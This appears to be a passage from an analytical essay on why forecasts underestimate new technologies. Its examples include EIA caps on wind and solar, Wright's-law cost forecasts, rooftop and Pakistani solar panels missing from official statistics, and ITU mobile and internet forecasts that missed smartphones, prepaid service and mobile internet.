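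A second Berkeley team, Osborn, LaCommare and colleagues (2001), used the EIA's 2001 model in *Potential for Renewable Energy Development*. The model limited wind and solar power to 10% of a region's generation. Raising this limit to 50% and extending the wind tax credit increased projected renewable capacity in 2020 by just 0.5 GW, almost all of it because of the tax credit. When the team also used lower costs from a joint study by the electricity industry and the Department of Energy, capacity rose by 50 GW. Lowering the assumed cost of wind power by about a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour roughly doubled wind capacity.

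So lower costs did increase sales in the EIA's model, at least for wind, but more building barely lowered costs. Photovoltaic capacity did not respond even to the lower costs, because at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, photovoltaic power was still far too expensive to compete. The EIA's own assumption for 2020 was about 14 cents.

It is hard to say how much the EIA changed as a result. Its *NEMS Model Documentation 2008* (2008) lists a "significant revision" of the long-term cost factors for wind, but that came seven years after the Berkeley studies and may have had other causes. In the EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2015* (2015), wind's capital cost still rises as good sites, grid capacity and land run short. The solar power section of the agency's 2025 model documentation still has a heading for short-term cost adjustment factors.

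The EIA's solar projections did change. *Solar Power*, an article from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours keeping nuclear power and other options open, reports that the 2000 outlook had solar supplying barely 0.02% of US electricity in 2020. The actual share had reached 1.3% by 2016. The 2018 outlook, which included lower panel costs and extended tax breaks, projected that solar output would grow ninefold by 2040. The 1990 outlook had been too optimistic, projecting a share of nearly 0.7% by 2010, when the actual share was 0.07%.

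### Forecasting from past curves

Way and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, took a different approach to cost. They used Wright's law without any limits and added an estimate of its error. For each year the forecast is

log c(t) − log c(t−1) = −b × [log x(t) − log x(t−1)] + u(t) + 0.19 × u(t−1)

where u is a random shock. The last term carries about a fifth of one year's shock into the next, because a good or bad year for costs tends to linger. The forecasters estimate b and the size of the shocks from a technology's own history, so a technology with a short or erratic record gets a wide range. The formula also allows costs to rise for a while, as solar costs did in the mid-2000s.

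Earlier work had tested the method on 50 technologies by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from past dates, using only the data available at the time. Across roughly 6,000 forecasts, the errors were about as large as the method predicted. Way and colleagues then repeated the test for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water. For the first three, most of the later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate, as expected from their wide ranges.

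Nine teams using large energy models produced 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year. The average projection implied a 23% drop over the decade, and the actual drop was 80%. Many of these models contain Wright's law, but they also limit how fast a technology can grow and set "floor costs", levels below which a cost can never fall. Solar costs have already dropped below several of these floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for floor costs, and they think excessive limits are an important reason why the projections failed.

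If the world replaces fossil fuels by about 2050, their method puts the cost of solar electricity that year between $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour, with 95% confidence. They estimate an 80% chance that this fast transition would cost less than keeping the present energy system. The range for solar is wide, but a planner can at least see how uncertain the forecast is.

Wright's law describes a correlation, and past data cannot easily show whether production causes costs to fall. A rival rule, a general form of Moore's law, has costs falling by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production, and it performed about as well in the tests. The difference matters to a government that hopes to make panels cheaper by buying them. But projections of unchanged demand are hard to explain even under the rival rule, because solar costs have fallen by nearly 10% a year for decades, and twenty more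 years at that rate would make panels about 88% cheaper.

Most technologies do not get steadily cheaper. After inflation, the prices of coal, oil and gas are about the same as they were 140 years ago, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Leaving out the effect of growth on cost does no harm when forecasting these technologies, which may be why, as Way and colleagues note, the IEA and other modellers did better on mature technologies.

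Way and colleagues also deliberately leave out half of the loop between growth and cost. They choose how much solar power the world builds and forecast only what it would cost, because small errors quickly grow into large ones when a model uses cost to project growth and growth to project cost. Their figures therefore show that cheap solar power is likely if the world keeps building it, but not how likely the world is to do so.

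That requires a forecast of growth. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, compiled 120 histories of how technologies spread. Adoption usually follows an S-curve: it grows slowly at first, then rises steeply, then levels off as the market fills. Forecasters commonly fit such a curve to the data so far and estimate the ceiling from it. Wagenvoort found that this method tends to underestimate the ceiling, even when 30% of the curve is already visible. He corrects for this and uses a lopsided curve that fits the histories better.

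The median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year (a petawatt-hour is a thousand terawatt-hours), roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% range runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours. If panels produce 18% of their maximum output on average, as Way and colleagues assume, the median corresponds to about 50 TW of capacity and the bottom of the range to about 8 TW. The IEA's Net Zero scenario has 15.5 TW, which is inside the range but close to the bottom.

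A range whose top is 36 times its bottom is too wide for an electricity company to use in deciding how many power lines to build. It can still help in checking a scenario, and the method does not always favour renewables. Wagenvoort's median for wind, about 5 petawatt-hours (range 4 to 17), is below what many climate scenarios require. The method also needs histories that cover the whole curve, so technologies that stalled early are probably under-represented. Nuclear power grew in the 1970s about as fast as solar and wind have grown recently, and then levelled off.

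### When a limit is justified

Modellers have good reasons for some of their limits. One is that many models choose the cheapest energy system over several decades, with all future costs included in the calculation. If such a model includes Wright's law, the cheapest plan may be to build an enormous number of solar panels at once, because the calculation includes the later fall in their cost. No real industry could expand that fast. Way and colleagues accept that such models need some constraint and that nobody knows the right one, but they object that the constraints always push the results in the same direction.

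Another reason is that a wind farm runs only when the wind blows, while a coal or gas plant can run when people need electricity. The EIA explained in its 2004 outlook that an intermittent source therefore adds less to the reliability of the grid. Cheng (2005), in a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, included both this effect and learning in an economic model. In the model, the cost of coping with intermittency rose with wind's share of the market and eventually limited that share, even though turbines were getting cheaper.

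Rising backup and power line costs could in principle justify even a flat projection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the panels for a megawatt-hour of electricity cost $50 and the backup and power lines cost $5. If twenty years of growth cut the panel cost to $30 and raise the other costs to $25, the total is still $55, and buyers have no reason to want more. A modeller who believes this can publish both figures and let others check them. The timing is harder to defend. As Koomey points out, the limits seem to take effect in the first year of every projection, while actual growth continues.

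Growth can also saturate. The Breakthrough Institute article, written around the EIA's 2018 outlook, warned that solar was showing signs of stalling in Italy, Greece, Germany and Spain, and that California would struggle to build the grid for much more than its 13% share. Those warnings were sensible for particular places, but world solar additions then grew about fivefold by 2024. A limit that holds in one country may have little effect on a global projection while other countries are still starting out.

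Grid costs can also fall. Way and colleagues find that batteries have been getting cheaper at much the same pace as solar panels. In their fast transition scenario, the world spends about $670 billion a year on electricity networks in 2050, compared with $530 billion if it keeps the present system. The whole energy system still costs less, at $5.9 trillion compared with $6.3 trillion. The calculation depends on the cost forecasts being right, but it suggests that modellers should treat the grid problem as a cost, which cheaper panels and batteries can outweigh, rather than as a fixed ceiling. Under the EIA's 10% ceiling, wind and solar power would have stopped at the same share even if batteries had become free.

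## Installations and sales that official statistics do not count

A forecaster can assume the right laws and use a good cost curve but still start from the wrong number. Most projections begin with official statistics for a recent year, but a statistical office may survey only power stations above a certain size, or only the companies on its list. If people get the technology from sources the survey leaves out, the base-year figure will be too low.

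The wrong growth rate usually causes more error than the low base. Suppose a country has 10 GW of solar in power stations that the statistics count and 5 GW on rooftops that they don't. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the next paragraph.) Power stations grow by 10% a year and rooftops by 30%. A forecaster who extends the official series for ten years projects 26 GW, but the country ends up with 95 GW. Adding the missing 5 GW to the base year and keeping the 10% growth rate raises the forecast only to 39 GW. The low base therefore accounts for 13 GW of the 69 GW shortfall, and the other 56 GW comes from applying the power stations' growth rate to rooftops.

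Sales figures also depend on what they include. "Electronic commerce" can mean goods sold to the public online, those goods plus flights and hotel rooms, or all of these plus orders between companies. If the three parts are worth $20 billion, $15 billion and $400 billion, the total is $20 billion, $35 billion or $435 billion, depending on the definition. Suppose online shopping then grows by 50% and orders between companies by 10%. A forecaster who applies the 50% rate to the widest total will overstate orders between companies by $160 billion.

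### Rooftop solar in the EIA's figures

The EIA's threshold is 1 megawatt, and until late 2015 its monthly electricity report covered only sites of at least that size. A typical home solar system has a capacity of 5 kilowatts, so it would take 200 of them to reach the threshold.

Scientific American's *U.S. Solar Is Producing 50 Percent More Electricity Than We Thought* compared the EIA's total for U.S. solar generation with one from the solar industry's trade association and the company kWh Analytics. For the year to March 2015, the EIA's total was 20.2 million megawatt-hours and the industry's was 30.4 million. Richard Matsui, the head of kWh Analytics, called the undercount an "open secret" and blamed the EIA's surveys rather than bias against solar power.

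The EIA soon reached nearly the same figure as the trade association, which had reason to favor a high one. In December 2015 the EIA began publishing monthly estimates for small systems, which produced an estimated 33% of the country's solar output that September (EIA, 2015). The industry's figures had implied 34%. Counting small systems raised the monthly solar total by about half.

The new figures are partly estimates, because electric utilities know how many of their customers have panels, and the capacity, but not necessarily how much electricity the panels produce. The EIA estimates output from local sunshine and the angles at which Californians usually mount their panels. It checked these estimates against output reported by companies that own panels on other people's roofs, and they were almost identical. The check is good but incomplete, because those companies may maintain their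 panels better than the average homeowner does.

The omission mattered little nationally at the time, because all solar power combined was equivalent to about 1% of US generation. But almost 40% of the small-scale capacity was in California, so a planner there who relied on the monthly report would have had a much less accurate picture than one in most other states.

The gap in the monthly data doesn't explain why the EIA's long-range solar projections were too low. The *Annual Energy Outlook* has included rooftop panels since 2006, although it splits solar power between parts of the model. In the EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2016* (2017), the renewables module covers only power stations connected to the grid, with a 150-megawatt array as the standard plant, and the modules for homes and businesses project rooftop panels. A reader who mistook the renewables module's figure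 for total solar power would have missed the rooftop panels that the agency had projected. None of these modules covers off-grid generation, because the EIA treats it as minor.

The short-term forecasts did have the gap, and the EIA can't defend these as mere projections. Utility Dive noted in 2016 that they still left out solar power "behind the meter", meaning panels on the customer's side of the electricity meter. The EIA first forecast small-scale solar in July 2017, about a year and a half after it added the monthly data. It expected capacity to grow from 14.3 GW in April 2017 to 21.9 GW at the end of 2018, a rise of more than 50% in 20 months (EIA, 2017).

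### Pakistan's unregistered panels

The EIA could at least ask utilities about their customers' panels, but in Pakistan utilities never learn of most panels. The official series covers net-metered systems, which utilities record because they credit the owners for surplus power sent to the grid. These systems had a capacity of 6.8 GW in June 2025, according to *Pakistan Electricity Review* (Naveed and Imran, 2026), a report from the think tank Renewables First.

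Even this narrow total varies by source. Business Recorder's *Solar adoption* gives 6,485 megawatts for the same date, citing the electricity regulator. The government's economic survey for 2025–26 gives 7,319 megawatts, according to Bhutta's *Power capacity jumps 8.5% to 49,651MW* (2026). As of January 2026, Pakistan had no official figure for its total solar capacity, according to pv magazine's *Pakistan's installed PV capacity estimated above 27 GW* (2026).

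Customs records give a much larger figure. *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy* (Jones, Imran and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by Renewables First and the energy think tank Ember, counts 47 GW of panels that China had exported to Pakistan by June 2025. This is an upper limit on installed capacity because some panels were still in transit or in storage, and Business Recorder describes importers filling their warehouses while prices were low. The report also compiles three estimates of installed capacity.

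| Evidence | Solar capacity (GW) |
|---|---|
| Net metering records, June 2025 | 6.8 |
| High-resolution satellite images of small areas, scaled up | 27.5 |
| Survey of 5,300 households and businesses, scaled up | 33 |
| Renewables First's combined estimate, June 2025 | 38 |
| Panels exported from China by June 2025 | 47 |

The installed total is uncertain by at least 10 GW, but even the lowest estimate is four times the registered capacity. A report by Pakistan's finance and climate ministries put 2024 solar imports at 17 GW, according to Geo News' *Pakistan becomes world's third-largest importer of solar panels* (2026). That is about twice the 8.3 GW that utilities had registered in total by December 2025.

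Leaving these panels out also makes electricity demand appear to fall when it is rising. Grid sales fell by 11%, from 125 to 111 terawatt-hours, between fiscal years 2022 and 2025 (Pakistan's fiscal year ends in June). Jones and colleagues estimate that total electricity use grew by 21% in the last two of those years, because output from customers' own panels rose from 15 to 51 terawatt-hours. On farms, grid demand fell by 38% while electricity use rose by a third, as farmers replaced diesel pumps with solar ones.

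The estimate of 51 terawatt-hours is probably too high. Renewables First assumed that panels produce about 16.7% of their maximum output on average, and deducted 10% from the output of systems outside net metering to account for wasted power. Applied to 38 GW for twelve months, these assumptions give almost exactly 51 terawatt-hours, but the country had 38 GW only at the end of the year. If capacity grew steadily from 11 GW in June 2023, it averaged about 31 GW over the final year and produced about 42 terawatt-hours. That would be 38% of grid sales, compared with the 46% in the *Pakistan Electricity Review*, so most of the uncounted electricity remains after the correction.

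The Pakistan Solar Association, a trade body, similarly estimates that customers' panels supplied close to 27% of all electricity in fiscal 2025, but it uses the same 51 terawatt-hours, so it isn't separate confirmation. Its data from Lahore's electricity company are more useful. Midday demand on that network fell from about 2.2 GW in 2024 to 765 MW in 2026, according to pv magazine's *Distributed solar supplied 27% of Pakistan's electricity in 2025* (2026). Demand then rises by more than 1.1 GW over four hours towards the evening. Solar panels would produce that pattern, whereas a general slump would have lowered evening demand too.

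### A demand forecast fitted to grid sales

Pakistan's planners use electricity demand to decide which power stations the country needs. Their method appears in the Independent System and Market Operator's *Indicative Generation Capacity Expansion Plan* (2025), which runs to 2035. They took sales data from 1970 to 2023 and estimated how sales to homes, shops and offices, industry and farms had responded to economic growth, prices and other factors. Then they projected each group's sales with

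sales this year = sales last year × (1 + g)^b × (1 + p)^c × (1 + l)^d

where g is economic growth, p is the growth in the real price of electricity, and l is the growth in a lagged variable, which carries over the effect of earlier years. The exponents b, c and d measure how strongly sales respond to each.

This equation has no term for solar panels. Pakistan had very little solar power for most of the period since 1970, so the exponents mainly describe customers who had to buy from the grid when they wanted more electricity, rather than customers in a growing economy who meet their extra demand with panels on their own roofs.

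It is still reasonable for these planners to forecast grid sales, just as it was for the officials allocating radio frequencies to forecast cellular traffic, because nobody needs to build a power station for electricity that people make at home. But the planners do need to know how quickly customers are leaving, and they allow for this explicitly only through net metering. They assume that utilities in the main national system will register 2,400 megawatts of new net-metered capacity in fiscal 2025, half as much the next year, and less each year until additions reach 120 megawatts in 2035. This adds up to 8,120 megawatts, with another 900 for Karachi's separate utility. Industry experts set these figures after looking at recent trends and a year of panel imports.

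The plan allowed for 1,325 megawatts of registrations across both systems in fiscal 2026, but provisional figures in the *Pakistan Electricity Review* show about 1,500 megawatts in the first six months. The slowdown may still come, because the government replaced net metering with a less generous scheme in early 2026. Jones and colleagues expect many owners to respond by buying batteries instead of more grid power. If they do, the official series could show solar power levelling off while people keep installing it.

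The planners also expect some demand to return to the grid. Power cuts caused by technical faults and fuel shortages reduce sales by 4,702 gigawatt-hours a year, and all the plan's scenarios add this amount back by 2028 as the network improves. Yet 73% of the households with solar panels are in rural areas, where, according to Jones and colleagues, customers had the least reliable supply. Some of the demand that the planners expect to return has probably already gone to solar panels.

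The planners have a case. The energy ministry had them move the base year from 2022–23 to 2023–24, which took in another year of lost sales. As in the invented example, though, a better base year does not correct the growth rate. According to The News' *Pakistan plans up to 70,720MW power expansion by 2035 amid demand risks*, the system's load factor (average demand as a share of peak demand) has fallen from at least 70% to about 58–60%, but planners regard the fall in grid use as temporary and expect the load factor to recover to around 70% by 2035.

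If they are wrong, the error will be expensive. Coal, gas, oil and nuclear plants together ran at 43% of capacity in fiscal 2025, and customers pay many of the fixed costs whether the plants run or not. Spreading those costs over fewer sales raises the price of grid electricity, which gives more people a reason to buy solar panels.

### Household batteries in the IEA's model

Lopez, Keiner and Breyer suspect that the IEA's model has a similar gap for storage. In their pv magazine column, they write that their investigation of the model "suggests" it includes only utility-scale batteries, the large installations that power companies run. It would then leave out home batteries and parked electric cars that can supply power, both of which could store midday solar power cheaply. This is their reading of the model, not a statement by the IEA.

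Their numbers don't establish that the IEA's model leaves out household batteries. The IEA's 2022 Net Zero scenario has 3.9 TW of batteries in 2050, against as much as 13.5 TW in earlier work from their university. But that work also has about four times as much solar power, and the IEA scenario has slightly more battery capacity per terawatt of solar, about 0.25 TW compared with 0.21. The difference in solar power could therefore account for the whole difference in batteries.

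Whether or not the model includes them, Pakistan has imported about $1 billion of lithium-ion batteries from China since fiscal 2017, and annual imports rose by 56% in fiscal 2025. Customs data do not show how many of the batteries went into homes.

### Checking a register from the air

Officials usually judge an estimate from satellite or aerial images by how well it matches the official register. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses aerial photographs to audit the register of rooftop solar in France. The audit covers only systems of up to 36 kilowatts, which make up 99% of grid connections.

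A neural network searched the photographs for panels and converted their area into capacity. Such a detector makes mistakes in both directions, so the team checked samples by hand in each French department, the country's main unit of local administration. Precision, P, is the share of detections that are real panels. Recall, R, is the share of real installations that the detector finds. The corrected capacity is

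corrected capacity = detected capacity × P / R

If the detector reports 100 megawatts, 80% of its detections are real (its precision) and it finds 60% of all installations (its recall), the estimate is 100 × 0.8 / 0.6, or about 133 megawatts. The team measured both rates on the final output, because recall had dropped from 0.84 for the network alone to 0.61 after later processing steps. They repeated the calculation with many plausible values of precision and recall to get a range for each department. They counted only panels that utilities had connected before the date of the photograph, and flagged a department only if the official figure fell outside its 99% range.

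Nationally, the detector found 2.90 GW, which the correction raised to 4.03 GW, 3.3% above the register's 3.90 GW. The match is less exact than it looks, because the estimate depends on the panel area assumed per kilowatt. The team used 5.5 square metres and considered values from 5 to 6 plausible, which puts the national total between about 3.7 and 4.4 GW. The register falls inside that range, so the audit gives no good reason to think France's national total is wrong. Two of the four authors also work for the transmission company whose data they were auditing, but their local results do not favour it.

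The register was missing capacity in 25 of the 93 areas, 228 megawatts in total, and in eight others it listed more than the photographs could account for. The worst case was Corse-du-Sud, in southern Corsica, where the register covered only 39% of the estimated capacity. Under the strictest combination of assumptions, capacity was still missing in 18 areas, 172 megawatts in total. The French register is safe to use for the base year of a national forecast, but not for planning the grid in Corsica.

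Part of the cause is administrative. One company distributes electricity to over 90% of French municipalities, and small local companies serve the rest. Within the same department, the register's coverage was 42% lower where a local company was in charge. The team attributes 45% of the 172 megawatts to how these companies pass on their data, and could not explain the remainder.

To protect privacy, the public version of the register also leaves out every municipality with fewer than ten systems, which removes 14,019 places where the detector found panels. When the team added up the published municipal figures, 32 areas seemed to be short of capacity, but only eight still did after the team allowed for the privacy rule. A forecaster who builds a local base year from the public data would repeat the omission without any sign that something was missing.

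Kasmi and colleagues expect larger gaps in the United States, where the main dataset on small solar systems is collected voluntarily from 72 organisations in 31 states, and smaller gaps in Germany, where owners register directly with the regulator. Nobody has yet run the audit in either country. *Observational daily and regional photovoltaic solar energy production for the Netherlands* (Laevens, ten Bosch and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Dutch network operators' register holds only about 85% of small household systems. The national statistics office finds more systems through tax records, because buyers can file a VAT return for their panels, but its list is still incomplete.

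Kasmi and colleagues argue that for Pakistan, corrected images would be the only measurement available, not an audit. But their detector also has a size threshold, and excludes systems smaller than about 11 square metres. The average Pakistani household with solar power has 2.4 kilowatts, which at the French ratio covers about 13 square metres, so many homes would have systems too small to be counted. The correction could make up for them only if the hand-checked sample contained small systems in the right proportion.

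## Technologies missing from the forecaster's list

The gaps described so far come from deliberate decisions, such as the EIA's choice to assume current law. But a technology can also be missing from a forecast without anybody deciding to exclude it. Forecasters often list the products already on sale, or ask experts which ones they expect, and then estimate a figure for each. The forecast has no figure for a technology that nobody mentioned, and no note explaining the omission.

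A missing technology is hard to find by examining the forecast itself. Side cases don't reveal it, because an agency can't vary the price of a product that isn't on the list. The total also looks complete, because every entry on the list has a number.

### The ITU's list of mobile services

The roughly thirty respondents to the questionnaire behind the ITU's 2005 traffic forecast included governments, the phone company France Telecom and the UMTS Forum, an industry group that promoted third-generation (3G) networks. The ITU used their answers to compile a list of 97 services that people might use on mobile networks up to 2020.

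The compilers tidied the wording but kept the respondents' content, so the list is uneven. It has eight entries for video calls and videoconferences, seven for colleagues working together on shared files, and five for browsing. It also includes betting, electronic voting, remote medicine and "robot security". It has no entry for social networks or for a phone app store selling third-party software.

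To get from the list to a traffic figure, the compilers sorted the services into categories. They used five speeds, from "very low rate data" to "super high multimedia", and four types of traffic: conversation, streaming, interactive use and background transfers. For each category, in each of six settings that combined a place (home, office or public area) with a population density, they estimated the number of users, how often each would start a session, how long a session would last, the data speed, and how much people would move about. Leaving movement aside,

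traffic = users × sessions per user × session length × data speed

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a square kilometre each start two one-minute sessions an hour at 100 kilobits per second. They generate 12 gigabits an hour. If a new kind of app leads them to start ten such sessions an hour, they generate 60 gigabits. The ITU combined its actual values for these inputs with other sources to produce a lower and a higher estimate of the spectrum that mobile services would need.

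The categories gave the forecast some protection against gaps in the list. Posting a photograph to a social network creates interactive traffic at a moderate speed, and the calculation already had a category for that. But the forecasters had no reason to expect so much of it. Under the bookkeeping formula, much of the shortfall would therefore count as modelled error, as it does with US oil imports.

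### What had changed by 2011

New devices and habits "were not foreseen", according to the ITU's 2011 review. Among them were touch-screen smartphones, which went on sale from about 2007. According to its figures, they made up 13% of the handsets in use by 2010 but generated over 78% of handset traffic. A typical smartphone used 79 megabytes of mobile data a month, compared with 3.3 for a basic phone.

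On those figures, the average handset used about 13 megabytes a month, four times as much as if every phone had been basic. Smartphones could therefore explain most of the gap between actual data traffic and some of the 2005 estimates, which was more than fivefold. The comparison is rough, because laptops with plug-in modems also added traffic, flat monthly prices encouraged people to use more, and the 2005 respondents had expected better phones than the basic models of 2010.

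One of the forecasts the ITU published in 2005 had data traffic catching up with voice traffic in 2015. Data traffic had already passed voice in 2009.

The 2011 review described several trends that were raising demand. Six of them concern devices or uses, so they can be checked against the 2005 list.

| Trend in the 2011 review | On the 2005 list? |
|---|---|
| Internet use on phones | Yes, in several entries |
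| Video | Yes, as streaming, downloads and mobile television |
| Machines that communicate with each other | Yes |
| Social networks | No |
| App stores | No |
| Smartphones, tablets and plug-in modems | No, because the list covered services, and "multimedia phone" is the nearest entry |

Social networks and app stores, the two missing services, came mostly from internet and handset companies. The questionnaire went to governments and telecommunications organisations, which would naturally think of services that a network operator could sell. This explanation is an inference from who answered, but it fits the list, which includes many grades of video call.

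"Not foreseen" is a little too strong, though. The 2005 compilers noted that handsets were getting better operating systems, more memory and cameras, and they suggested that 2004 might count as "Year 1 of the Personal and Portable Internet". The Japanese contribution predicted that the difference between browsing on a phone and on a computer would gradually shrink. Others at the ITU had foreseen more. ITU's *Bright Future for Cellular Mobile* (2000) predicted that 3G would turn the ordinary handset into "a portable Web-ready computer". Tim Kelly, an ITU analyst, called mobile internet the likely "next big thing" in a draft editorial, *Mobile Internet* (2000). Two years later, Srivastava, Goodrick and colleagues at the ITU devoted a whole report to it, *Mobile Internet 2002*.

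The idea was therefore available, but the forecasters still had to estimate how many people would use it and how much. Some respondents forecast daily traffic per user in 2020 of hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes, while a smartphone in 2010 used 79 megabytes in a month. The ITU attributed the spread to differences in settings and assumptions, so the high figures were not averages for the world's phone owners. But they show that a respondent could expect very heavy traffic, perhaps from high-quality video calls, without expecting the iPhone.

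The 2011 review was also meant to influence the ITU's next round of studies, which it urged to take account of rising traffic. It took its traffic figures largely from Cisco, which sells network equipment. Because it compares traffic with "some of" the old estimates, it doesn't show how the higher ones did. Even so, the review called the 2005 global estimates "quite conservative", and agencies rarely publish such unfavorable checks of their own forecasts.

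### Mobile subscribers in the 1990s

The ITU had underestimated mobile phones before. Kelly (1996), in *Forecasting the mobile communications market*, said the industry had been through "a decade of getting it wrong". In 1991 and 1992, three consultancies had expected Europe to have 11.5, 16 and 20 million mobile subscribers in 2000. It already had more than 19 million by mid-1995. Kelly then listed the latest worldwide forecasts, including the ITU's. RCR Wireless' *U.S. Demand Spurs Worldwide Market* gives a sixth, from the market research firm Euromonitor.

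| Forecaster | Mobile subscribers worldwide in 2000 (millions) |
|---|---|
| Motorola | 200 |
| MTA-EMCI, excluding some newer digital services | 246 |
| ITU | 260 |
| Euromonitor | 271 |
| AT&T | 300 |
| Ericsson | 350 |
| Outcome | about 740 |

The outcome was 738 million according to ITU (2015), nearly three times the ITU's forecast and more than twice the highest one.

Part of the ITU's error came from its starting figure. Its forecast implied growth of 29.5% a year from a 1995 base of about 71 million subscribers, but its later country table, *Cellular subscribers* (2001), gives 90.7 million for 1995. Growth of 29.5% from the higher base would have produced 330 million, so the low base explains about 70 million of a shortfall of nearly 480 million. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was actually 52% a year.

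The forecast probably left out poorer countries, where mobile phones later spread fastest, and prepaid service, which let people buy calls in advance without a contract or a credit check.

Kelly's paper included poorer countries, discussing China, the Philippines, Thailand, Indonesia and Pakistan, and describes growth in the Asia-Pacific region as spreading from high-income to low-income countries. Euromonitor also expected revenue to shift towards Asia, Latin America, Eastern Europe and Africa. TFI (1995), a forecasting firm, expected developing countries to keep world growth at 40% a year or more. Growth of 40% a year from its 1994 figure would mean about 410 million subscribers in 2000. That was closer to the actual total than the other forecasts, although TFI expected much of the growth to come from cellular equipment used in place of fixed telephone lines.

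Better figures for poorer countries would not have fixed the ITU's forecast either. In 2000 the United States, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom together had 268 million subscribers, more than the ITU had expected for the whole world. China had grown from 3.6 million to 85 million but still had only 12% of the world total, and all of Africa had under 16 million.

Prepaid service is a better example of a product missing from the forecasters' list. Operators introduced it in Portugal in 1995, and the ITU wrote in 2000 that it "precipitated an explosion" in the number of users. By then three-quarters of Italy's subscribers were prepaid, as were more than half of those in Mexico, Portugal and South Africa. The text of Kelly's 1996 paper does not mention it, though Kelly noticed that cheap packages for people who made few calls were helping some markets to grow. ITU's *Executive Summary* of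 1999 described the idea as so appealing that it was "surprising it took so long to develop".

But the forecast would have been too low even without prepaid service. At the end of 1998 the world had more than 300 million mobile subscribers, of whom 40 million were prepaid. Contract customers alone had therefore already reached about 260 million, the number the ITU had forecast for 2000. Some prepaid customers would presumably have signed contracts if they had had no alternative, so without prepaid service the number of contract customers would have been even higher. Prepaid service probably does explain much of the growth in the following two years, when the total more than doubled.

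Forecasts that included prepaid service could also be badly wrong. In December 1998, RCR Wireless (1998) reported that the consultancy Strategy Analytics expected Western Europe to have 67.6 million prepaid and 104.1 million contract customers in 2003, about 172 million in total, with contracts regaining momentum. By 2000, Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy, France and Spain alone had 188 million customers.

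The ITU did something similar a year later. By 1999 it knew about prepaid service and knew that developing countries were growing fastest. Yet in its *World Telecommunication Development Report 1999*, it expected mobile subscribers to overtake fixed lines only towards the end of the next decade, though it allowed that lower prices could bring the date forward. Mobile subscribers overtook fixed lines in 2002. In the same report, the ITU expected mobile revenue to pass fixed-line revenue in about 2004, and that forecast held up. According to E-Commerce Times, the ITU later reported that 2004 would probably be the first year in which mobile service earned more.

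The difference between the two forecasts may be due to prepaid service. Prepaid tariffs in Europe were designed for people who made few calls, and saved them an average of 40%. Millions of new low-spending customers would raise the number of subscribers much faster than revenue, so an analyst who forecast only revenue could have ignored them fairly safely.

Developing countries and prepaid service mattered far more for forecasts made around 2000. Almost 80% of the growth in mobile subscribers between 2000 and about 2004 came from developing countries. The World Bank's blog on digital development put prepaid service at 77% of all new subscriptions worldwide since 2000, and 96% in Africa. A forecast made in 2000 that left out prepaid service would have missed most new subscriptions.

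### Internet access without a computer

In the 1990s an internet user was normally someone with a computer and a telephone line, and official forecasters measured internet use against the number of lines. When the ITU launched a report on the internet in September 1997, its secretary-general, Pekka Tarjanne, said there had been 86 users per thousand main telephone lines at the start of that year and forecast about 300 by 2001 (*TELECOM INTERACTIVE 97 Opening Press Conference*, 1997). According to Lightwave's trade summary of the report, *Global development of Internet to continue* (1998), growth depended on the supply of telephone lines and personal computers, and on people's ability to use the computers. For developing countries, the ITU suggested putting public internet access in libraries, universities and community centres. The report did mention mobile phones, as one of several things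 that would make the internet easier to reach.

The forecast did fairly well. By the ITU's later figures, 6.5% of the world's people, or about 400 million, used the internet in 2000, and there were about 980 million fixed lines. That is roughly 400 users per thousand lines, compared with the forecast of 300 for 2001. The assumption that people needed a line caused little error over four years, because nearly everyone who went online in that time did need one.

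The omission would have caused a much larger error over twenty years. In 2015 the world had 3.2 billion internet users, more than three for every fixed telephone line in 2000. A forecaster could not have reached that number by applying any sensible growth rate to telephone lines.

At least one early forecast was too high. The United Nations' *Human Development Report* of 1999 estimated that there were 143 million internet users in mid-1998 and forecast more than 700 million by 2001, according to a summary by IndustriALL, a federation of trade unions. The number came close to 700 million only in 2002. Forecasters who extended the recent growth rate could overshoot even while making the same assumption about computers and lines.

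The assumption also shaped policy targets. In March 2002, Kelly, Minges and Gray proposed goals for 2006 in *World Telecommunication Development Report 2002*. In richer countries, more than 90% of households should have a telephone, more than 50% should have a computer, and more than 50% should have an internet connection. In poorer countries, a mobile signal should reach more than 90% of the population, with no target for internet access. Kelly and colleagues warned that the targets for richer countries might need revisiting once mobile internet developed, so they had recognized the omission but did not yet have a target for mobile internet. A household that went online only by phone would have counted towards the internet target but not the computer target.

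The economist Charles Kenny has written about making this mistake. In a 2002 paper, Kenny argued that the internet was largely irrelevant to people in extreme poverty. Advocates of wider access wanted public kiosks, but Kenny calculated that one hour of use a week would require a subsidy of about $50 per person per year, or about 14% of the income of someone living on a dollar a day. Kenny also expected poor people to have little use for the internet even with access, because many could not read, did not know the languages used online, or had no bank account. Kenny recommended making telephones available to everyone instead.

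In *The Internet and Development Two Decades Later*, published by the Center for Global Development, Kenny revisits that argument and admits that he "utterly didn't foresee" the mobile internet. About 11% of the world's people were online in 2002. By the time he wrote the review, 63% were, most of them using cheap mobile phones. Even in the poorest countries, more than a fifth of people were online.

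The sum of $50 may have been accurate for kiosks, but kiosks were the wrong thing to cost, and better data on kiosks would not have shown this. Kenny made the same kind of mistake about demand by treating the lack of a bank account as a reason the internet would be of little use. In 2007 the M-PESA service in Kenya began letting people bank by text message, and banking became one of the main uses of mobile phones.

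Kenny's policy advice was nevertheless nearly right, because the universal telephone access he recommended for other reasons also brought poor people online. He blames his errors on demand more than on infrastructure, and concludes that governments should be slow to build networks far beyond current needs, since nobody can be sure which network the next important use will require. The lesson is reasonable, but it also suits his long-standing scepticism about subsidies for very fast broadband.

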